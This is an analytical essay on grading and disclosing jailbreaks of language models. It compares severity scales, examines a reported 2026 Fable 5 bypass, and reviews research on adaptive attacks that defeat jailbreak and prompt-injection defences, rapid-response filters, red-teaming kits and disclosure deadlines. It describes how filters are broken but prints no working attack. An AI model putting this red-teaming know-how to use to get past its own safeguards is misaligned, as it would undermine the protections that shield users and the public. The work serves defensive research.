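Anthropic's draft distinguishes two kinds of skill that are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in getting language models to produce what the attacker wants. A jailbreak may need a very skilled prompter yet produce only what a novice hacker would find useful, or the reverse. Anthropic scores ease of weaponization as if the attacker already has the technique, so the difficulty of finding it counts only once.

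The scales differ most on secrecy. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique can score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but a technique that is very easy to find gets the full score. The draft doesn't specify which score applies when both are true, as with a simple trick that one researcher has reported but many users could find by chance. The Forum's scores depend on what it would take to find the technique. That is the better guide for deciding whether to publish, because keeping a trick confidential doesn't protect people if others will soon find it.

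### How the scores combine

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is possible soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

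The Forum puts capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. It then adds the two together to get a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. This should keep a trivial jailbreak from getting a high rating just because it is well known, and a very powerful one from looking minor because it is hard to find.

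Anthropic's method of adding scores protects less against this. If each of its four axes ran from zero to four, a well-known, easy and broad jailbreak with a gain of only 1 would total 13, while a confidential one with a gain of 4, a breadth of 1 and zeros elsewhere would total 5. Graders could raise the second jailbreak's level but could not lower the first's. The confidential jailbreak plainly calls for more care in a decision about publication, so the order of the totals would be misleading. The Forum's ceiling looks like an improvement, though how much it helps depends on how tightly it limits scores.

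A scale with no baseline at all answers a different question. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an organisation that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the jailbreak can be retargeted, and F how faithfully the output supplies the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and averages 80% fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. The score is useful for measuring how badly filters fail and how far an attack transfers. But a famous jailbreak and an unknown one would score the same if they worked equally well, even when the famous one gives attackers nothing new.

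### One jailbreak graded twice

In this invented example, a team discovers a jailbreak that lets a hosted model find software flaws that freely available models miss. The jailbreak also works, without changes, for writing malware. Discovering it took a large computing budget, and a skilled person has to guide most attempts. At first, the team tells only the vendor. Later it posts the method along with code that automates everything. The scores below, also invented, use the Forum's four axes.

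| Axis | Known only to the team and the vendor | Posted with code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 11 |

Publication raises the likelihood part from 1 to 6 and leaves the severity part at 5. The post makes the jailbreak easier to find and the code makes it easier to use, but neither changes what the jailbroken model can do. Posting the written method without the code would give a total of 9, since anyone could look it up but would still need skill to use it. If the gain were zero, the same rise in likelihood would not make the jailbreak important on this scale.

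The totals are not final ratings, because the Forum's rule on capability gain could hold the published version below what its 11 points suggest. The score for ease of deployment also rises only if the code is new. If the team had already automated the attack while it was confidential, that score would have been 3 from the start, and publication would have changed only the ease of discovery. Scoring it this way seems too generous to a packaged tool, which thousands of people can use as soon as it is released.

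### Fable 5, June 2026

The United States government had no agreed scale to apply when it restricted an AI model over a reported jailbreak in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Someone who completely defeated those safeguards would, in principle, have the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

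Within days, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* identifies him as Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. He also published what he described as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. Anthropic did not confirm that the prompt was genuine and said the examples he posted didn't prove a bypass of its core safeguards. Either way, the prompt would add little for attackers, since Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. The dispute over whether to call this a jailbreak doesn't settle whether the posted examples would add anything for attackers.

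The government acted on a different report. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

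During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and compared the outputs with those of other models. It says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On that evidence, the jailbreak added no capability and would be rated informational on the later CJS scale.

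Anthropic attributes the result to how it set up its classifiers. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique gave access to routine defensive work that the margin was blocking, but not to the model's dangerous abilities. A jailbreak can therefore defeat a filter exactly as its finder claims and still give an attacker nothing, especially if the filter is very cautious.

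The comparison is the right kind of test, but it has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models, and a model can find a flaw much more easily if it has a hint about where to look. Second, the test covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. Even if weaker models can match those, the technique might have drawn more out of a model as capable as Mythos 5, so officials had some reason to worry. Likewise, when a team tests its own tool, any gain it finds is a minimum, and it should try to get more harmful outputs before reporting a low figure.

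Anthropic trained its new classifier despite the extra false alarms. When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. By the company's account, honest users lost some of Fable 5's help so that Anthropic could close a bypass with no demonstrated gain for attackers. This may have been reasonable as a way to end the suspension, but it is hard to justify by the severity of the bypass alone.

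Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirms that Fable 5 was returning to its customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* cites Anthropic for the claim that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, so it isn't independent support. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Confirmation from the Center itself would be valuable, but it would still concern the safeguards as a whole, not how much attackers gain from this bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", which is consistent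 with Anthropic's description of it as narrow but doesn't confirm the tests.

An agreed scale would probably have made the response in the first days less drastic, because officials would have had to ask early whether weaker models could do the same. Someone other than Anthropic would still have needed to run the comparison.

### Harms and interests outside the scales

Both scales grade only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. This is perhaps natural for the Frontier Model Forum, which noted in an earlier report that each member company names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its own safety framework. But an AI model's filters also cover other serious harms. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a test published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress. Its investigators jailbroke four widely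 used chatbots that had all refused at first, and each chatbot produced a viable plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. Neither scale has a score for this kind of harm. The plans alone don't show that the chatbots made the investigators more capable, because that would require knowing what the same people could have planned in 12 hours without a chatbot.

0DIN's score covers more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. The fidelity scores measure how much prohibited content a model produces, so a team would still have to compare that content with what is already available.

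The companies whose products are at stake also helped write both cyber scales. The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The companies' involvement is useful because they know their models better than anyone. But a low grade can spare a company an expensive repair or a suspension, and a high one can support a request that a researcher stay silent. A researcher should therefore keep a record of the baseline comparison so that others can check the grade, whoever assigns it. Neither scale subtracts the benefit to defenders, so even a fair grade covers only part of the decision to publish.

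Harassment needs a different measure because sending abuse takes no expertise. A tool adds to the harm by getting more messages through to their targets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that abusers send 10,000 messages a week, and a platform's filter lets through 10% of them, or 40% if abusers use misspellings that everyone already knows. If every abuser switched to a tool that gets 60% through, the tool would add 2,000 messages a week, rather than the 5,000 suggested by comparing it with the 10% rate. As with a cyber jailbreak, the baseline is what attackers can already do without the tool, but the increase is measured in people hurt rather than level of skill.

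For images of child sexual abuse, the assessment should measure how many known images would escape the fingerprint check and how many services use the same check. Each image that circulates again harms the person in it, even if the people sharing it could have found others elsewhere. The argument that attackers already have something just as good, which can justify publishing an old jailbreak, is therefore much weaker here. Even a small measured gain for attackers would be a reason to keep such a tool private.

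## Judging what defenders would learn from it

The severity scales leave out the benefit to defenders, so a team has to estimate it separately. A released attack can show that a claimed protection fails, supply examples for training a filter, let other researchers reproduce a result, and provide a common test. These uses require publishing different amounts of detail, and most require less than the team has.

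| Use | The finding alone | Example inputs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a protection fails | Enough to warn users, if they trust the finder | Enough for the vendor to confirm the failure | Helps to test whether a repair stops new variants |
| Training a filter | Too little | A few may be enough | Produces more examples, though a vendor can often do this itself |
| Reproducing a result | Enough for simpler attacks, with a full description | Enough to check those particular examples | Matters most for complicated attacks |
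| Common test | Too little | Enough for a fixed test | Necessary for a test that adjusts to each defence |

### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers often test a new defence against existing attacks. Someone who knows about the defence can design an attack to defeat it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence that does very well in tests against existing attacks can still fail against an adaptive one.

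In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The defences were meant to stop small changes to an input, usually an image, from fooling a classifier. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, which hardly anyone did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen, using only well-known techniques. They contacted the developers before submitting the paper and offered them code or examples. One group didn't reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

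Tramèr and colleagues then published the code for every attack and explained how they had arrived at each one. They suspected that developers tested their defences badly in part because earlier papers had shown only the final, successful attack. This is a good argument for publishing in detail, but the decision to publish was fairly easy here because the defences were research proposals, not filters that a company relied on to protect the public.

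Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did much the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others were against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email.

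| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---:|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One of the defences trained on known attacks let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. In a selected subset of scenarios, the participants as a group beat the defence every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. This doesn't mean that a typical participant could beat it every time.

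These results refute the claims of robustness, but they don't show that the filters are useless. The team used a great deal of computing power and guided its search with the detectors' confidence scores, which real attackers often can't see. It was testing whether each defence could fail, not how easily. It also accepts that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Another comparison found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one small model, these attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when fixed in advance and 41.8% when adaptive. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its authors had some incentive to show that the others fail.

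Some filters have held up much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system of classifiers that went through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result, although an attack that obtained seven of the eight would not have counted as a success. The result also comes from the system's own developers, and the attacks on live safeguards in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* are a good reason to want tests by outsiders as well.

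Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their automated attack, but argue that withholding the work would be more dangerous because companies would keep deploying defences that only appear robust. That argument clearly supports publishing the success rates. A company that learns its filter fails 96% of the time doesn't need the code to stop trusting it. The code is more useful to developers who want to test a new defence before making claims about it.

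Outsiders may need access to the defence more than they need a new attack. The developers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study had released their source code or provided it on request. With that kind of access, a tester can often adapt an old attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a team that attacked Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences in the 2025 study. The team made only three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation, and the modified attack succeeded in every attempt.

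### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

A company can also use an attack to improve its filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies learn to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, rather than expect to build a filter that resists everything. In the paper's best method, a language model takes one successful jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The company then trains its classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless requests, and sets the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as many requests as before.

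Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models. After the classifier had seen one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%. For altered versions that the classifier had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average when the classifier had no imitations, compared with about 1.3% when it had all 1,000.

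This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that vendors can fix jailbreaks quickly, at least for attacks that resemble the reported one. But the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, and nobody designed an attack after studying the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to exploit knowledge of how a company responds. The method also comes too late if a single answer can do great harm, since an attack has to succeed before the company has an example to work from.

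Later work suggests that companies will have to keep doing this. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and found that it slowly became less reliable as jailbreaks changed. Regular updates worked fairly well because the changes were gradual, but an entirely new technique would probably get past the updated detector too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, uses commercially. For each new technique, Sangfor's defenders write a description and collect at least 30 examples, which a model uses to produce training data. So although one example may be enough in an experiment, a report with a few dozen varied examples is probably more useful in practice.

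All this favours private sharing. A vendor can get most of the benefit from a small set of inputs and a short description, because it can write the imitations itself without the attack code. Private sharing can also reach more than one company. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want the members to exchange jailbreak data regularly.

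The best argument for publishing some of this material is that it would help smaller companies. Sangfor, for example, collects new techniques from its clients and its own red team, but also from recent papers and security forums. A researcher who finds a weakness is unlikely to contact every company like it, but could describe the weakness publicly and offer the examples to companies that ask.

### Why a stronger attack may be a worse lesson

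Researchers usually judge a jailbreak by how often it works. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each category of attack improved a defence. They ranked ten categories by success rate on an undefended model, and again by how well the model resisted attacks after seeing examples from each category. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The most successful category worked 62% of the time but ranked seventh for usefulness to the defence, while a category that had never worked on the undefended model ranked second.

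The rankings exaggerate the difference, since the category in seventh place gave a defence score of 0.846 and the best score was 0.904. The comparison also covers only one small model and one way of defending it. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a high success rate as evidence that defenders will learn a lot.

The combination of attacks made a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues scored another model, giving 80% of the weight to resisting attacks and 20% to answering harmless questions. The undefended model scored 0.196. Examples from the two most successful attacks raised this to 0.572, slightly below the average of 0.618 for random pairs. The best pair reached 0.854. A second attack adds little if it exposes the same failure as the first, so two weaker attacks may be more useful together if they expose different failures.

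If v(S) is the score of a defence built from a set of attacks S, the gain from adding attack a is:

gain = v(S with a) − v(S)

Zhou and colleagues average this gain over every order in which a defender could add the attacks. The result is a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among the members of a team. For a decision about publication, though, the gain over the attacks that defenders already have is more relevant. In an invented example, a defence scores 0.20 with no examples, 0.70 with examples from either attack A or attack B, and 0.72 with both. The average gain from B is 0.26, because B adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second. But if defenders already have A, releasing B adds only 0.02.

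### What others need to reproduce a result

Researchers often release code so that others can check their results, but the code isn't always necessary. *Jailbreak Foundry* used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, eight of them from the text of the paper alone. The agents took 28 minutes on average. The rebuilt attacks had almost the same average success rate as the originals, mainly because results that were too high offset results that were too low. Individual results differed from the published figure by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by as much as 20.

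If a detailed paper is enough to rebuild an attack, publishing the code gives little extra help to attackers or to researchers trying to reproduce it. The code would help both groups most when the attack is hard to rebuild, like the one in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Sharing the code privately with one or two independent teams would let them check the results.

Even with the code, outsiders may not be able to verify an attack on a hosted model. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often change closed models without announcing it. If an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has repaired the filter. A dated record of the model version, the inputs and the full answers is therefore valuable, and whoever found the attack can show it to a trusted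 third party without publishing it.

### Shared benchmarks and testing kits

A benchmark lets researchers compare filters on the same test. JailbreakBench, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes, has 100 kinds of harmful request, split evenly across ten categories chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. It also collects working attack inputs. HarmBench lets researchers run many automated attacks against many models and score the results in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's models, cites both as ways to standardise such tests. Zhou and colleagues used JailbreakBench, and Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench.

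Testing kits are meant mainly for companies with a product to check. Microsoft's PyRIT helps a red team automate its attacks on an AI system and record the results. Nvidia's garak runs a large collection of known attacks against a model and reports which ones worked. Both are free and open source. They are most useful to a firm that has built a chatbot on somebody else's model and has no specialists of its own. Anyone can run them, but most of the attacks they contain are already well known.

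According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), companies try thousands of jailbreaks on a model before release and use the results to decide whether it is ready for the public. This encourages developers to build filters that stop the attacks in the test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect results on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) similarly criticises JailbreakBench because its fixed prompts represent only attackers who don't adapt.

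The scores can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that 20 of the 28 benchmarks, testing frameworks and earlier surveys it compared judged attacks only by success rate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note that many tests count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks make the model's answers considerably worse, although the best ones do little or no damage. A stricter test, like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checks whether the answer covers enough of the topics a useful answer would include.

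An attack on a public benchmark becomes less informative over time because developers train against it. It can still show that a new version of a filter has not become worse, but a good result no longer shows that the filter would stop new attacks. Benchmark designers can deal with this by keeping part of the test private and regularly replacing the public part. A team with a new attack could offer it for the private part, so that many vendors' filters could be tested against it without anyone publishing it.

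### The case against another jailbreak paper

In the ICLR blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) argues that most new jailbreak papers teach researchers very little. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for slightly higher scores. The first jailbreaks showed that simple changes to a request could defeat a model's refusals. Many later papers show only that a variation on a known method works a few percentage points better. Researchers still test models with the original transferable attack from 2023 rather than its slightly stronger successors.

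Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. After the first well-known paper, the important work found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or defended against them, and security researchers didn't write hundreds more papers about the same attack. He would accept a jailbreak paper that breaks a defence its developers claimed was robust, reveals a new kind of weakness, or examines a new kind of system. Showing that a small change gets past a patch adds little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

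Rando also reports some objections. One is that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance. He accepts this and recommends asking outsiders early. Another is that incremental work can train people who later make larger discoveries. He largely agrees but thinks they could learn as much on more promising problems. Others say that AI systems are becoming harder to break. He replies that much of the added difficulty comes from companies surrounding their models with additional components that outsiders can't examine, and that every system has still failed in some way.

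A stronger objection is that vendors' claims need regular checking, even when researchers learn nothing new from the checks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. They say developers also have an incentive to understate the severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices. In summer 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade it associates with "little external input".

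Government institutes also test some models, so such testing is not the only check. But for many filters nobody else is checking in public, so the objection is a good one. It justifies testing repeatedly and publishing the results, which doesn't require publishing each new attack. A tester can run the same attacks on every new version of a model and report how many succeeded. A new attack may even be more useful to the tester unpublished, because the vendor can't prepare for it. The vendor will want to see it to repair the filter, so the tester will need new attacks from time to time.

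Rando's argument is mostly about what deserves a research paper. A routine jailbreak can still be worth reporting to the vendor or counting in a table of results, but it seldom justifies releasing a tool.

### Questions to ask before a release

A release is more likely to be useful if the team has good answers to these questions:

- Has anyone claimed that the filter stops this kind of attack? Breaking a defence that people rely on corrects a mistake. Breaking one that everybody knows is weak usually doesn't.
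- What would a defender do differently after seeing it? If the defender already has an attack that exposes the same failure, the new one is probably redundant, even if it succeeds more often.
- Does the attack still work on the current version, and has an expert confirmed that the answers are harmful? Without both, a vendor may spend time repairing something that needs no repair.
- Would a less detailed release do the same job? If the success rate is enough to warn users, or 30 inputs are enough to train the filter, the benefit to defenders is not a reason to release the code.
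- Can the people who would use it get it privately? Publication adds most when many defenders need the material and the team can't identify them.
- Would the attack be more useful as a private test? Once it is public, developers can train against it, and a filter that stops it may still fail against the next one.

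## Reporting privately and setting a publication date

Many researchers who choose coordinated disclosure name a publication date when they first report the flaw. Software security researchers and vendors settled on this practice after a long dispute. AI companies have adopted only parts of it, so someone who finds a way past a content filter gets less guidance than someone who finds an ordinary software bug.

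### From secrecy to deadlines

CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. In its early years, people who found a flaw usually told CERT/CC or the vendor and waited, sometimes for a very long time. Some lost patience and posted full details on public mailing lists, especially Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that vendors fixed flaws only when customers knew about them. Vendors replied that the postings helped criminals, and in 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

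Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, though at first vendors usually chose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team therefore began giving vendors 90 days before publishing the details, whether or not a fix existed.

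By July 2025 the team had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a fix. This record suggests that deadlines work, but there was no comparison group of vendors without one. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors took effort away from reports without a deadline to fix the flaws it reported, so part of the gain may have come from vendors handling its reports first.

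Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe one link in a chain of exploits, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This is much less true of content filters, because a working jailbreak is often the whole attack, and a reader with no special skill may be able to use it the same day. A researcher can still hold a vendor to a deadline, but should plan to publish less on that date if the vendor hasn't fixed the filter.

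### The deadlines now in use

Until November 2026, a vendor that met Project Zero's 90-day deadline got another 30 days for customers to install the patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives vendors 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90. The company will generally wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days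 For Serious Bugs* notes that the new terms don't generally cover bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic.

Other organisations' policies range from a two-week limit to no deadline. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a 14-day limit for flaws that people report privately to the companies and volunteers who distribute open-source operating systems. This limit is easier to meet because the lists ask reporters to consider contacting the software's own developers first, so that a fix is ready. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, usually allows 60 days under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timing open by default when the company finds flaws in other people's software. CERT/CC's long-standing default is 45 days.

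| Who publishes | Default deadline | Room for change |
|---|---|---|
| Openwall's private lists | At most 14 days | None; under 7 days preferred |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | 14 more days if the vendor is making progress; 7 days in total if attackers already use the flaw |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier or later in unusual circumstances |
| Transluce | 60 days | Longer by agreement, if the developer is making an honest effort |
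| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | No grace period; rare exceptions for hardware |
| OpenAI | None | Keeps the right to publish, for instance in the public interest |

Google's bounty programme pays outsiders for finding flaws in the company's products. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports that it receives on or after 1 December 2026 and rewards with $10,000 or more, but only once at least 30 days have passed since it fixed the flaw. This will let other researchers learn from good reports, but it puts no pressure on Google to fix anything, because the waiting period starts only after a fix.

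Project Zero shortened its deadline because of language models. They help attackers find flaws, so somebody else is now more likely to know already about a flaw under embargo. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so the extra month no longer kept much secret. And the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves it no time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

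The point about patches hardly matters for a hosted filter, which has no public patch to study. Agreeing on what counts as fixed is even harder for filters than for software, because repairs are seldom complete. A researcher who promises to wait for a fix could spend a year arguing about whether the filter is fixed, and setting a publication date in advance avoids this.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers. They also said that vendors might neglect more severe reports from other people, and that those who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic's dashboard of its own reports provides some support for this. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to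 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the share should rise, but volunteers will struggle to meet a 30-day deadline at this volume. A large AI company that runs its own filter has paid staff and only one system to update, which makes a short deadline fairer.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because it affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw but not how likely they are to find it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* explains. Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws. For content filters, Anthropic's approach seems better for hurrying the repair, since each extra week of exposure does more harm when the flaw is severe. But a severe jailbreak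 with no repair is also the worst kind to publish in full, so severity is a reason to publish a warning early and the method much later.

### The chance that somebody else finds it

Keeping an attack private protects people only while nobody hostile has the same attack. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the research organisation RAND examined about 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that others find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports in the bug records of several large software projects and found that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second, independent finder within a year.

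If the risk is the same every day, a yearly rate p gives this chance of rediscovery within d days:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(d/365)

| Yearly rate | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 1.8% | 5.4% |

At these rates, a 90-day embargo was fairly safe. Cutting it to 30 days would have lowered the chance of rediscovery by less than four percentage points and given the vendor two fewer months to make repairs.

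But the daily risk probably isn't constant. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that about 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days, nearly four times what the formula gives for a yearly rate of 20%. People tend to look in the same places at the same time, such as after a new product comes out or a new testing method spreads. This probably happens with filters too, since thousands of people try to break a new model in its first week.

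The two studies also predate language models that can find flaws. Google says that its bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but it doesn't give the total number of reports, so we can't tell how the rediscovery rate for a single flaw has changed. If the daily risk of rediscovery had also risen fifteenfold, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be about 20% at RAND's rate and 56% at the higher rate of Herr, Schneier and Morris.

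A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose finders pick flaws at random from a large pool. If there are n reports and N flaws, the number of duplicates is roughly:

duplicates ≈ n² / 2N

The chance that any one flaw gets a second report depends on the number of reports divided by the size of the pool of flaws (n/N). If the pool stays the same size, a 3.9-fold rise in reports (the square root of 15) is enough to raise duplicates fifteenfold. Each flaw's daily risk of rediscovery then also rises 3.9 times. Starting from a 20% yearly rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days rises from 5.4% to about 19%. If the pool and the number of reports both grow fifteenfold, because Google has more products or AI finds kinds of flaw that nobody could find before, duplicates also rise fifteenfold, but the chance for each flaw doesn't change.

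Google's count may also include weak reports that AI agents wrote in bulk, and flaws that the same person reported twice. Many finders may have run the same AI model on the same product, in which case their discoveries weren't really independent. Those duplicates are still relevant, because an attacker can run that model too.

Other evidence also suggests that rediscovery has increased, but doesn't establish by how much. In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic says it sees "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no number. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice, which would be little evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaws.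 Rediscovery has probably become more common, and a 90-day embargo is riskier than it was in 2017, but a fifteenfold increase for each flaw is not the most likely possibility.

No comparable rediscovery rate exists for jailbreaks, and it would differ greatly between a simple wording trick and an attack that takes months of specialist work. The vendor can best judge whether others have found the same attack, because it can check for matching reports and for similar attempts in its logs. A researcher should ask the vendor about this during the embargo and publish earlier if others have found the attack.

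### Which findings need advance notice

Some weaknesses in a filter don't call for an embargo. Transluce, for example, generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer before publishing, but decides case by case whether to give any notice of behavioural flaws.

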